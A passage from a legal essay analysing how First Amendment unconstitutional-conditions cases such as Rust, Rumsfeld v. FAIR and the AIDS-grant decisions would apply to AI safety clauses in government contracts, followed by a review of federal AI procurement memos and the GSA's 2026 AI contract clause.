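An agency could cite the case to defend a technical safeguard on equipment it helps pay for, such as required security software on a university's computers. A developer would point out that the safeguard in the library case was easy to turn off. It could add that Rehnquist assumed without deciding that libraries, which are public bodies, could claim that a condition violated their speech rights, so he did not need to consider how strong a private company's claim would be.

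Justia, a legal information site, comments on *Velazquez* that these cases seem to follow no general rule and that the Court looks closely at the facts of each. Moreland (2023) finds more order and groups the free speech decisions under "germaneness", which broadly means how closely a condition relates to the benefit, but concedes that this may be more a standard than a rule. Germaneness fits the library case well, since libraries already excluded pornography when choosing their collections. It fits less well with the Court's next major decision, in which universities stood to lose research money over how their law schools treated job recruiters.

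### Military recruiters and law schools

Many law schools refused to help employers that discriminated by sexual orientation, including the armed forces, which then excluded people who said they were gay. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which denied funding from the Department of Defense and several other agencies, including the Departments of Education and Transportation, to any university that gave military recruiters less access to its students than it gave any other employer. If one law school refused equal access, the whole university lost the money, though not its students' financial aid.

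Some law schools had tried to comply while showing disapproval by sending military recruiters to the undergraduate campus to interview students. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Department began to insist on equal treatment, and Congress later added that requirement to the statute.

The Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), an association of law schools and faculties, argued that the schools had to choose between their free speech and their universities' funding. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Justice Samuel Alito did not take part.

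Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that the Court's earlier decisions supported both sides. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984) the Court had rejected, with little discussion, a college's First Amendment objection to a funding condition because the college could decline the money. In *Umbehr* and the library case it had said that government may not deny a benefit on a basis that infringes free speech. Roberts did not have to choose between these positions because he concluded that Congress could have ordered universities to admit the recruiters, and "a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if it could be constitutionally imposed directly".

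Courts can use this rule to uphold a condition, but they should not use it to strike one down. Roberts wrote that the Solomon Amendment would be unconstitutional if Congress could not impose it directly. Applied generally, that principle would invalidate the condition the Court upheld in *Rust*, because Congress could hardly order every doctor to stop counseling patients about abortion. Roberts did not question *Rust*, and he declined to say when a condition on university funding goes too far. If a direct order would be invalid, a court still has to decide whether the condition stays within the funded program.

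### Why hosting recruiters was not speech

Most of the opinion explains why a direct order would have been valid. Roberts first reasoned that the law regulated schools' conduct. It required them to give military recruiters equal access but left them free to say whatever they liked about military policy. The government's lawyer conceded at oral argument that a school could post signs next to the interview room and help organize student protests.

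The schools answered that hosting the recruiters forced them to carry the military's message. The Court had accepted similar claims from a parade organizer, a newspaper and a utility company with its own newsletter. Roberts replied that in those cases the unwanted speech altered the speaker's own message. Every group that marches in a parade affects what the parade communicates, but a law school that arranges job interviews is only helping its students find work. Nor would anyone think the school agreed with everything a recruiter said, Roberts reasoned, since the Court had already found that high school students can distinguish what a school sponsors from what the law makes it permit.

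The schools also said that treating the military differently was a form of protest, like burning a flag. Roberts thought that an observer who saw recruiters interviewing elsewhere on campus could not tell whether the law school disapproved of them or had run out of rooms, so the message came only from the school's explanation. If an explanation could turn conduct into speech, he reasoned, a person who refused to pay income tax as a protest could demand First Amendment review of the tax code. Even if the schools' conduct did count as expression, the law would survive the lenient test for neutral rules that limit speech only incidentally, because the military would recruit less effectively if schools gave it worse access than other employers.

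The scheduling emails were a harder question because they consist of words. A school that emailed students about other employers' visits had to do the same for the Army. Roberts accepted that the First Amendment applies to compelled statements of fact, even the time and room of an interview. But he called this compelled speech "plainly incidental" to a rule about conduct, because the law did not dictate what the emails said and required them only if the school sent them for other recruiters. He compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which also makes an employer take down a sign that reads "White Applicants Only", and considered the emails very different from making a child recite the Pledge of Allegiance.

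The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that the case matters outside the military too, and the structure of the opinion supports that reading. Roberts stressed that courts defer most to Congress when it raises armies, and military needs affect how much weight the government's interest gets if the conduct is expressive. But his reasons for treating access as conduct and the emails as incidental do not depend on military needs. A civilian agency that buys chatbots can use those reasons, though it could not expect the same deference about whether its rule was needed.

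*FAIR* is the most useful of these cases for a government. If a legislature could order every developer to test its models and guard their weights, an agency can ask for the same things in Clauses A and B without violating the First Amendment. The duty also need not be closely related to what the money funds, since a law school's recruiting had little to do with its university's transportation research. A developer could not turn its refusal to test into protected speech by calling it a statement of principle, just as the tax protester could not by refusing to pay.

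*FAIR* gives less support to Clause C. The report of test results follows from a duty to test, much as the emails followed from a duty to give equal access. But Clause C prescribes what the report must cover, and it applies even if the developer reports to no other customer. The published safety framework is even less like an email giving a room number and a time, because the developer must explain its own judgments about risk across all its models. An agency could still use Roberts's rule if a law requiring every developer to publish a framework would be valid, but it would have to show this under the tests for compelled disclosure. Clause D regulates no conduct to which the speech could be incidental. It would require the developer to adopt an opinion, which is much closer to the pledge than to the email.

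## The limit on conditions reaching outside the funded program, 2013 to 2024

After *FAIR*, the government could attach to its funding any duty it could impose by law. The Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned a promise to oppose prostitution, which the government could not require by law.

In 2003 Congress authorized billions of dollars for private organizations that fight HIV/AIDS abroad. It barred the use of the money to promote or advocate the legalization or practice of prostitution or sex trafficking. It also denied the money to any group without "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking", except the World Health Organization, United Nations agencies and two other international bodies. The agencies in charge made each recipient state its opposition in the award document.

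The American groups that sued wanted to stay neutral on prostitution while they did work such as preventing mothers in Kenya from passing HIV to their children. They feared that, by adopting the policy, they would offend some host governments and lose the trust of the prostitutes they needed to reach. They also thought they might have to censor privately funded discussions about preventing HIV among prostitutes. They did not challenge the limit on spending.

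The groups won 6–2, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a law ordering people to adopt the policy would plainly violate the First Amendment, so the question was whether Congress could make it a condition of funding. He distinguished conditions that "specify the activities Congress wants to subsidize" from conditions that use funding as leverage over speech outside the program. He placed the policy in the second group because a group that has declared its opposition to prostitution to get federal money cannot then claim to be neutral "on its own time and dime". The government also conceded that the spending limit alone kept federal money from promoting prostitution, and Roberts concluded that the policy must go further than that.

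While the case was pending, the agencies had tried to fix the problem by allowing affiliates, which had helped save the lobbying restriction in *Regan*. A group could adopt the policy and let an affiliate speak freely, or stay neutral and set up an affiliate to take the money and adopt the policy. Roberts rejected both options because an affiliate can speak for a group that has to keep quiet, but it doesn't help a group that has to profess a belief. If the public sees the affiliate as separate, the group still has no way to express its own view, and if the public sees them as one organization, the group looks hypocritical.

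The government also argued that federal grants free up private money, which a group could then spend on promoting prostitution. Roberts replied that the government had no evidence that grants replace private money instead of paying for extra work. He added that *League of Women Voters* would have been decided differently if the argument were correct.

### Choosing partners who agree

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought Congress was only choosing suitable partners. He wrote that government has to take sides on policy and may hire people who believe in what it is doing. The United States need not distribute food aid through Hamas, however efficient Hamas may be at delivering welfare. It also need not run a healthy-eating program through an "American Gourmet Society" that has nothing against healthy food but does not insist on it. Scalia considered a group's opinion of prostitution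 relevant to the job because suppressing prostitution was part of the strategy against AIDS. He said this principle would not let the government bar companies that refused to condemn prostitution from bidding on defense contracts.

He also called the majority naive about money, arguing that when the government pays for an organization's AIDS work, the organization has more of its own funds to spend on everything else.

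Roberts answered that the agencies were doing more than selecting partners. They could end a grant later if the recipient broke with the policy, and the government admitted that it wanted recipients to adopt its position. He said the case did not concern the government's power to work with people who already agree with it. An agency that funds AI safety research could therefore still prefer applicants with a record of taking the subject seriously. Scalia thought courts would find it impossible to separate such a preference from a required commitment, and he predicted frequent lawsuits. The distinction is hard to draw when every applicant knows what the agency hopes to hear. It is easier to maintain if the agency judges past work and leaves statements of belief out of the agreement.

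Clause D, the policy favoring AI regulation, does what Roberts said the government may not do. Scalia's reasoning would not clearly justify it either, because a company's opinion about regulation has little to do with how well its chatbot works, just as a defense contractor's opinion of prostitution has little to do with its aircraft.

### Foreign affiliates

The government kept applying the policy to foreign organizations, including the American groups' affiliates incorporated abroad, many of which shared the groups' names and logos. The groups sued again, arguing that audiences would attribute an affiliate's statements to them. They lost 5–3 at the Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), and Kagan again took no part.

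Justice Brett Kavanaugh combined the rules that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and that a separately incorporated affiliate is legally a separate organization. He added that the American groups could disclaim what their affiliates said, and that any confusion came from the groups' own choice to affiliate. He read the 2013 decision as protecting American groups from having to work through affiliates, not as protecting the affiliates themselves.

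Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, replied that the case was about American speakers. He asked whether the government could make CNN's Mexican affiliate run a story praising American border policy. He wrote that audiences identify a speaker by the name they see and never look at the incorporation papers. Breyer's account fits the 2013 opinion better, since Roberts's point about hypocrisy depended on what the public would think. Kavanaugh's rule is the law, however, and is easier to apply.

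Suppose an American AI developer has a separately incorporated research company in London, and a federal agency offers that company a grant on the terms of Clause D. The London company could not object under the First Amendment. Its parent probably could not object on its behalf either, even if both use the same brand. The parent could still publicly disagree with the policy, and the agency could not make the parent adopt it. If the London office were only a branch of the American company, it would have a much better argument, because it would not be a separate foreign organization.

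### Who defines the program

Under *FAIR* and the 2013 decision together, a condition is valid if the government could impose the same duty by law. Otherwise, the court asks whether the condition specifies what the public money pays for or regulates the recipient's speech outside the funded work. The government may generally set terms for the funded work, although *Velazquez* shows that some restrictions on speech are invalid even there. It may not use the money to control the recipient's other speech, and requiring the recipient to adopt a belief always does that.

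The limit's weakness is that the government writes the description of its own program. Congress could have described the 2003 program as fighting AIDS through organizations opposed to prostitution, and the required policy against prostitution would have looked like a term of the program. Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives a starker example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Employing the Anti-Leveraging Test to Effectively Protect Grantee Speech*. The government may fund medical research, and it may pay institutions to promote a war. If it may also combine lawful aims in one program, it could offer research grants only to institutions that support the war and call that support part of the program. An agency could similarly announce that it buys chatbots "from companies that manage severe risks across all their models", and so make the company-wide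 safety framework in Clause C a term of the purchase.

Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear" and that the government can always stretch a program's definition to cover a condition. He answered with Kennedy's warning in *Velazquez* about reducing the First Amendment to a semantic exercise. Judges can infer from this that they should reject some definitions, but not which ones. Roberts's comparison of the two conditions is more useful. If a narrow rule already limits the money to its intended purpose, a court has reason to suspect that a broader rule serves some other purpose. But a careful legislature could leave out the narrow rule, and the broad rule would then serve a purpose within the program.

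Bagenstos proposes a more definite rule, drawn from the Court's earlier cases. The government would have to give recipients a meaningful chance to separate the funded work from their own speech without undue burden. The charity in *Regan* and the clinics in *Rust* had that chance, but the broadcasters in *League of Women Voters* did not. Bagenstos accepts that some public money will indirectly support speech the government dislikes. He says the Trump administration's demand that Harvard close all its diversity programs would fail because it left the university no way to run them with private money.

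Bagenstos's rule improves on the Court's answer because a judge can examine whether separation is possible without accepting the government's description of the program. The rule would count against the framework in Clause C, since the developer cannot exclude its other models from that framework. The agency could reply that it needs to know how the whole company handles risk, because the same staff and procedures produce every model, including the one it is buying. The rule does not fully answer that reply, since a buyer may have good reasons to look beyond the product.

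*Rust*, as the Court later explained it, depended on whether the government was paying for its own message. *Nonprofits, Speech, and Unconstitutional Conditions* criticizes the Court for moving in 2013, without admitting it, to asking whether the speech fell inside the program, and argues that this allows much heavier limits on recipients. The concern is real for a grant to study AI risks. The researchers speak for themselves, but an agency could claim control over their conclusions on the ground that it paid for the study.

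Blocher, in *New Problems for Subsidized Speech*, finds the line between conditions inside and outside a funded program appealing, but thinks it shares some of the difficulties of public forum law, the rules for speech on government property. Those rules also depend partly on what government says the property is for. A Cato Institute essay instead proposes a historical test, under which government could control speech in a funded project where an enduring tradition supports it, but could not adjust the project's scope to control more speech. Courts could then rely on more than the government's own description of the project, though there is little tradition to consult about buying AI models.

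Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) want closer review of conditions written by the executive branch, especially when the officials have not set such terms before or when they combine conditions across programs that Congress created separately. Congress would keep more freedom to define its programs. Their proposal would matter a great deal for AI safety terms that agencies write on their own, but it would not by itself settle whether a term written by Congress falls inside the program.

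### The stricter rule for land permits

When government demands property in return for a building permit, courts apply a test that it cannot so easily satisfy by how it describes the deal. In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beachfront. The state said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the beach would not restore that view. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city would let a store expand only if its owner gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. Those demands had some connection to the expansion, but the city had not shown that they were in proportion to its effects. Government must now show that what it demands has an "essential nexus", or real connection, to the effects of the building and is roughly proportional to them.

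Five days after the first ruling for the AIDS groups, the Court extended this test in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District*. Coy Koontz wanted to build on Florida wetlands and offered to preserve most of the rest of his land. The water district wanted more, including money for work on wetlands elsewhere, and denied the permit when he refused. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* reports that Alito, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that the test applies to demands for money and to permit denials. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Court unanimously applied it to conditions set by legislatures. The justices left open whether a fee on a whole class of properties needs the same tailoring as a demand on one owner.

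*The Factual Reality of Koontz v. St. Johns* (2015) observes that these cases give property owners more protection than the general doctrine would. The Supreme Court has not applied the test in its speech cases. The closest equivalent is the germaneness that Moreland finds in the speech cases, but it does not depend on the size of the demand. Even relevance has a limited role after *FAIR*, and in 2013 Roberts rejected Scalia's view that it should be the main question.

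The land test would be awkward to apply to a purchase. In a permit case, a judge can compare the demand with the traffic or flooding that a building will cause. An agency buying a chatbot is not permitting a harm that the developer must offset, so the judge would have to compare the clause with something else, such as the risks of using the product. Clauses A and B would do well on that comparison because they require testing and security for the model the agency is buying. A framework covering every model would seem disproportionate when the agency is buying only one.

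*Koontz* could also help a developer that refuses a condition. The Court held that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine protects a landowner who rejects the government's terms and loses the permit, as well as one who accepts them. A developer that turned down Clause D and lost the contract could argue that the same principle lets it sue. But *Koontz* was about land, and an agency would say that buying from someone else is different from denying a permit.

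### Pressure through other companies

Government can also pressure a speaker through companies that do business with the speaker. In the Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of using insurers to punish its gun-rights advocacy. The NRA offered its members insurance through several companies, and some of the policies broke state law. According to the complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London in February 2018 that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. Two months later she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies paid fines totaling $13.3 million and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful.

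The justices had to assume that the complaint was true, and they ruled unanimously that it stated a First Amendment claim. Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing its speech. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that could reasonably be understood, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts consider the official's authority, what the official said and how the recipient reacted, and no single factor decides the case. Vullo could not defend herself by showing that some of the insurance was illegal. It also did not matter whether her offer to Lloyd's was a threat or an inducement, because either can be coercive.

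Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed but wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. The insurance policies were not speech, so she thought the facts might fit a retaliation claim better than a censorship claim. In a retaliation claim, the NRA would lose if Vullo would have taken the same action even without a retaliatory motive. The Court sent the case back and left the lower court free to decide whether Vullo was immune from damages.

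If an agency tells its contractors to build only on models that have passed tests for dangerous capabilities, it pressures developers that may have no contract with it, but the pressure concerns testing. If officials instead told the contractors to drop a developer because its chief executive had criticized the officials, the developer could sue under *Vullo*. A purchasing officer cannot fine anyone as Vullo could, but a contractor that depends on federal business may take a warning about future contracts just as seriously.

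### Purpose and consent

Mitchell Berman, a law professor, has argued that courts misunderstand what makes a conditional offer wrongful. He set out his theory in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2001 and applied it to Medicaid funding in the *Texas Law Review* in 2013. Berman separates compulsion, which is pressure so strong that it leaves no reasonable choice, from coercion, which is a threat to do something wrongful. On his account, a threat to withhold a benefit is coercive if withholding it after a refusal would be wrongful, as it would be if the government did so to punish or discourage the exercise of a right. A threat to withhold even a small grant can therefore be coercive, while a very generous offer may be hard to refuse without being coercive.

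Berman's approach spares judges from choosing a baseline and would make it harder for an agency to protect a condition by redescribing the program. But judges would have to identify the government's real purpose, and it often has several. In 2003 Congress could have wanted both to change what AIDS groups said and to hire groups that would help suppress prostitution. Government lawyers will nearly always offer a purpose connected to the program. Roberts did not need to choose between these purposes, because the required policy reached the groups' private speech whatever Congress intended.

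Hamburger argues that a single recipient cannot release the government from constitutional limits by signing an agreement, because the Constitution is a law that the people made to limit government. He allows that consent can matter where a right depends on it. For example, a police search may be reasonable because the owner agreed to it.

Thomas took nearly the opposite position in his concurrence in the 2020 case. He called the antiprostitution policy "the reasonable price of admission" to a program that groups could decline, so in his view it compelled nobody to speak. He noted that the Constitution itself requires officials to swear to support it. A more moderate reply to Hamburger is that people often give up constitutional rights by agreement, as when they plead guilty. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* notes that the decisions allowing such waivers generally emphasize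 consent.

Hamburger is persuasive about required beliefs, where the Court reached the same result even though the groups were free to decline the money. He is less persuasive about limits on speech within a job. If consent didn't matter, it would be hard to explain why the CIA can hold its officers to secrecy agreements or why a clinic can accept the rules in *Rust*. The disagreement would matter for the framework in Clause C. On Hamburger's reasoning, a court would ask only whether a law could make the developer publish the framework. Under the Court's test, an agency that lost on that question could still argue that the framework was part of what it was buying.

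## Federal AI purchasing terms, 2020 to 2026

The first federal terms for AI applied directly only to the agencies that used it. In December 2020 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for agencies' use of AI outside national security. The AI had to be accurate, for example, and "safe, secure, and resilient". Vendors had to follow the principles only if an agency wrote them into a contract.

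In September 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, issued memo M-24-18 on buying AI. The office told agencies to seek documentation of how vendors had trained and tested their systems. For generative AI, which produces text or images, this could include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

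About six months later, on April 3, 2025, with Trump back in office, the budget office replaced that memo with M-25-22, which governs AI purchases, favors American AI and limits what vendors may do with government data. The office also issued a companion memo, M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, which makes the agency responsible for most of the testing. Before an agency relies on a "high-impact" system, such as one that helps decide who receives benefits, it must test the system and assess its likely effects.

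Testing under M-25-21 mainly checks whether a system does its particular job. A benefits tool could pass easily even if its underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack, the kind of danger Clause A of the example contract is meant to find.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order concerns the content of a model's answers. It tells agencies to buy large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, only if they comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

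The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma.

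Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, except for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An official who asks for the best case for a higher minimum wage can therefore get one. Because the exception also covers judgments that are "readily accessible", a developer that instructs its model to favor some view might comply by showing users the instruction. The principle would then work partly as a disclosure rule.

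Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies should apply the order. The budget office's director, Russell Vought, issued it on December 11. Every solicitation for an LLM after that date must include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

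The memo covers any LLM an agency buys, whatever its intended use, although Vought acknowledged that neutrality will matter less for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents than for other products. National security systems are exempt, but he encouraged agencies to apply the terms to them where practicable. Agencies do not have to apply the terms to models they get under a free open-source license, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. The memo also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administrative work.

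### What vendors must supply

To judge whether a model complies, an agency must ask the vendor for the developer's acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. A card is a summary that often covers how the developer trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests.

Large developers already produce most of this paperwork, so the burden is light. The paperwork also gives agencies some safety information, although the order is about bias. But a card describes only the product on offer, unlike the safety framework in Clause C.

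Under Vought's memo, an agency that wants more assurance can request much more information, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results and methods of the vendor's tests for political bias. Agencies may also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with another government's regulations. These extra requests should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles, so the memo gives an agency little basis for demanding, for example, a developer's research on biological weapons.

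The memo also includes a limit that developers care about. Where practicable, agencies should avoid terms that "compel a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". This protects a trade secret from the buyer but, unlike Clause B, does not require the vendor to guard the weights against theft. It may still help security a little, since each additional copy of the weights could be stolen.

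Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or a company that has built a service on another developer's model. Vought recognized that such a vendor can supply only what the developer is willing to share, and told agencies to take this into account. A customer may therefore ask the developer about training and filters that the customer cannot change.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. To support termination, the memo tells agencies to state in the contract that the relevant neutrality requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". That wording could also help the government prove a False Claims Act case, because a company is generally liable under the Act only if its false statement was material to the government's decision to pay. A vendor would therefore have reason to be careful about promising that its chatbot has no ideological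 slant.

### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, so a clause it adopts can cover a large share of federal AI purchases. In March 2026 it published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) traces the draft to M-25-22, but the draft also includes the neutrality principles and goes well beyond both memos.

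Under the draft, the government would receive a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies". A developer would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. That seems to mean GSA would tolerate refusals the model had learned in training, but not a filter or usage rule that the company could turn off.

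The clause would also override conflicting commercial terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes this as overriding vendors' safety policies. It gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with the entire clause, although it deals with that supplier under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

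Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the draft appeared during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a similar demand for "all lawful purposes". In both cases the government used its buying power against a safety practice, a developer's decision about what its model should not do. Much of the same legal reasoning applies to a clause that requires a safety practice. If an agency may specify that the chatbot it buys has been tested, it has a good argument that it may also specify a chatbot without the vendor's usage limits.

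The same GSA draft required vendors to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's guardrails. GSA wanted models to have guardrails, but it wanted to decide for itself which limits applied to government users and to learn of changes it had not chosen.

GSA's March draft was stricter on neutrality than Trump's order in one respect, because it left out the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. Read literally, the draft barred vendors from intentionally building a partisan answer into a product, even for a speechwriter who wanted one. It required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, and it kept DEI as the example of a dogma.

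GSA also reserved the right to test the deployed system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", using its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret. It could suspend a system until the vendor fixed the problem. If an agency terminated a contract because the system violated the neutrality principles, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

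### The June revision

After contractors objected to the March draft, GSA published a new one on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft drops both the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. It would let the government use a system only for the purposes set out in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. Without the ban, a developer could again sell the government a product that declines some requests.

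Neutrality was the one area where GSA's June version was stricter, according to Pullin and colleagues. Vendors would have to "ensure" that a system complied, instead of making commercial efforts. No developer can promise that every answer will comply, because an LLM's output varies and people disagree about what is neutral. GSA also dropped the reference to DEI and listed ways a vendor might introduce a slant, including its choice of training data and system prompt.

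The draft gave vendors some protection in return. GSA would have to reveal its benchmarks if it cited bias when acting against a vendor, and contracting officers would have to cap the shutdown costs in advance. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the draft required written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination, and let vendors keep trade secrets out of their documentation.

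The clause still applied to developers, operators and service providers that might have no contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Covering developers mattered most for neutrality, because only the developer can change what a model learned in training.

Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, for the news site FedScoop, that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected. The industry worried mainly about promising something it could not deliver, and the software industry group BSA called implementing the neutrality principles infeasible. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also named the principles as a main concern, because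 they worried about political control.

### The clause in force since October 2026

In late September GSA issued a final version as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the agency had received more than 75 comments over the summer and would take more before adopting a permanent rule.

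The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Companies that use AI only in their internal systems fall outside it, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Its main terms on testing, security, disclosure and model behavior are:

- Testing. The government may run automated tests on the system as its employees use it. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. Vendors must make best efforts to provide the tools for this, as Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains. Before replacing a model, they must also make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new one alongside the old, for 30 days for a major version and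 15 for a minor one.
- Security. Service providers may see government data only as far as the contract requires. When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the data and anything built for the government, including "fine-tuned model weights", which are weights adjusted for the government's use.
- Disclosure. A vendor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful, counted from when it identifies the change. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. It must also summarize the steps a system took to reach an answer, to the extent the system records them.
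- Model behavior. A vendor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to give factual answers, to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty.

The duty on factual answers replaced most of the neutrality language. The ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" and the list of principles are gone. But vendors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to the clause. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about voluntary standards turning into requirements. She thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

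GSA kept strong remedies. Its June proposal would have let the government suspend a system until the vendor fixed its performance. Will reports that the government may now suspend use "at any time". If an agency terminates for cause, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs of at most 25 percent of the affected order's value.

GSA's clause takes a narrower approach to safety than the four example clauses. Clause A requires the developer to test for dangerous capabilities before delivery, while GSA's clause gives the government the right to run its own tests on the deployed system. The government could test whether the system helps with cyberattacks, since safety is one of the listed subjects, but the terms above do not require it to. The deletion duty covers weights adjusted for the government and does little for the base model, which Clause B would protect.

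GSA's seven-day notice resembles the disclosure duty in Clause C, which requires the vendor to report the results of the Clause A tests to the agency. GSA's notice must describe what changed, why, how the vendor evaluated the change and what harmful effects it found. Zava notes that the deadline gives no advance warning, because it runs from when the vendor identifies the change. An agency could therefore use a model with weaker guardrails for some time before being told. Like the rest of the clause, the notice concerns the product under contract. None of the terms listed requires vendors to publish a safety framework or make promises about models the government does not buy.

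### Security standards and testing agreements

Congress has linked purchasing to security more directly for the military. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires and to apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules. This is the closest federal counterpart to Clause B. Because Congress ordered the standards, a contractor would have trouble arguing that the Pentagon lacked authority to impose them. The contractor could still argue that a particular standard exceeded the statute.

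The government has also arranged AI testing through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The agreements were not funding conditions, because neither company had to accept testing to win contracts.

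An agency could turn such testing into a condition by buying only from developers that take part, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May 2026. The neutrality memo would not prevent this, because Vought excluded from it the development of tests and standards for general use, including red-teaming methods. A developer might find government-run testing harder to accept than Clause A, because it would have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. But government-run testing burdens speech less than Clauses A and C together, because the developer hands over a model and does not have to report any results.

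### The argument over neutrality

Trump anticipated the free speech objection in his order, which states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace, but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. The argument is that the government, as a buyer, can choose what it buys. Similarly, an agency that orders a history of the Coast Guard can reject a manuscript full of campaign slogans, and the author can still publish it elsewhere.

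*Rust* supports the argument, and so does the government speech doctrine, at least for some uses of AI. When a federal agency puts a chatbot on its website to explain tax forms, the public takes the answers to be the agency's, and the agency can choose its own message. Under *Finley*, an agency may also use broad, content-based standards when it selects among competitors. Vought allowed agencies to use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation includes relevant criteria, so neutrality can affect who wins as well as who qualifies.

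The truth-seeking principle is easy to defend on these grounds because accuracy is a basic measure of a research tool's quality, and whether a date is correct does not depend on anyone's politics.

Ideological neutrality is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as an ideology. The order names DEI, which gave critics evidence that it was aimed at one side. A model that volunteered the benefits of a diverse workforce would seem to violate the order, but the order gives no comparable example from the other side, such as a model that volunteers criticism of diversity programs. If an agency suspended the first model and kept the second, a vendor could argue that the agency was enforcing an opinion and calling it neutrality.

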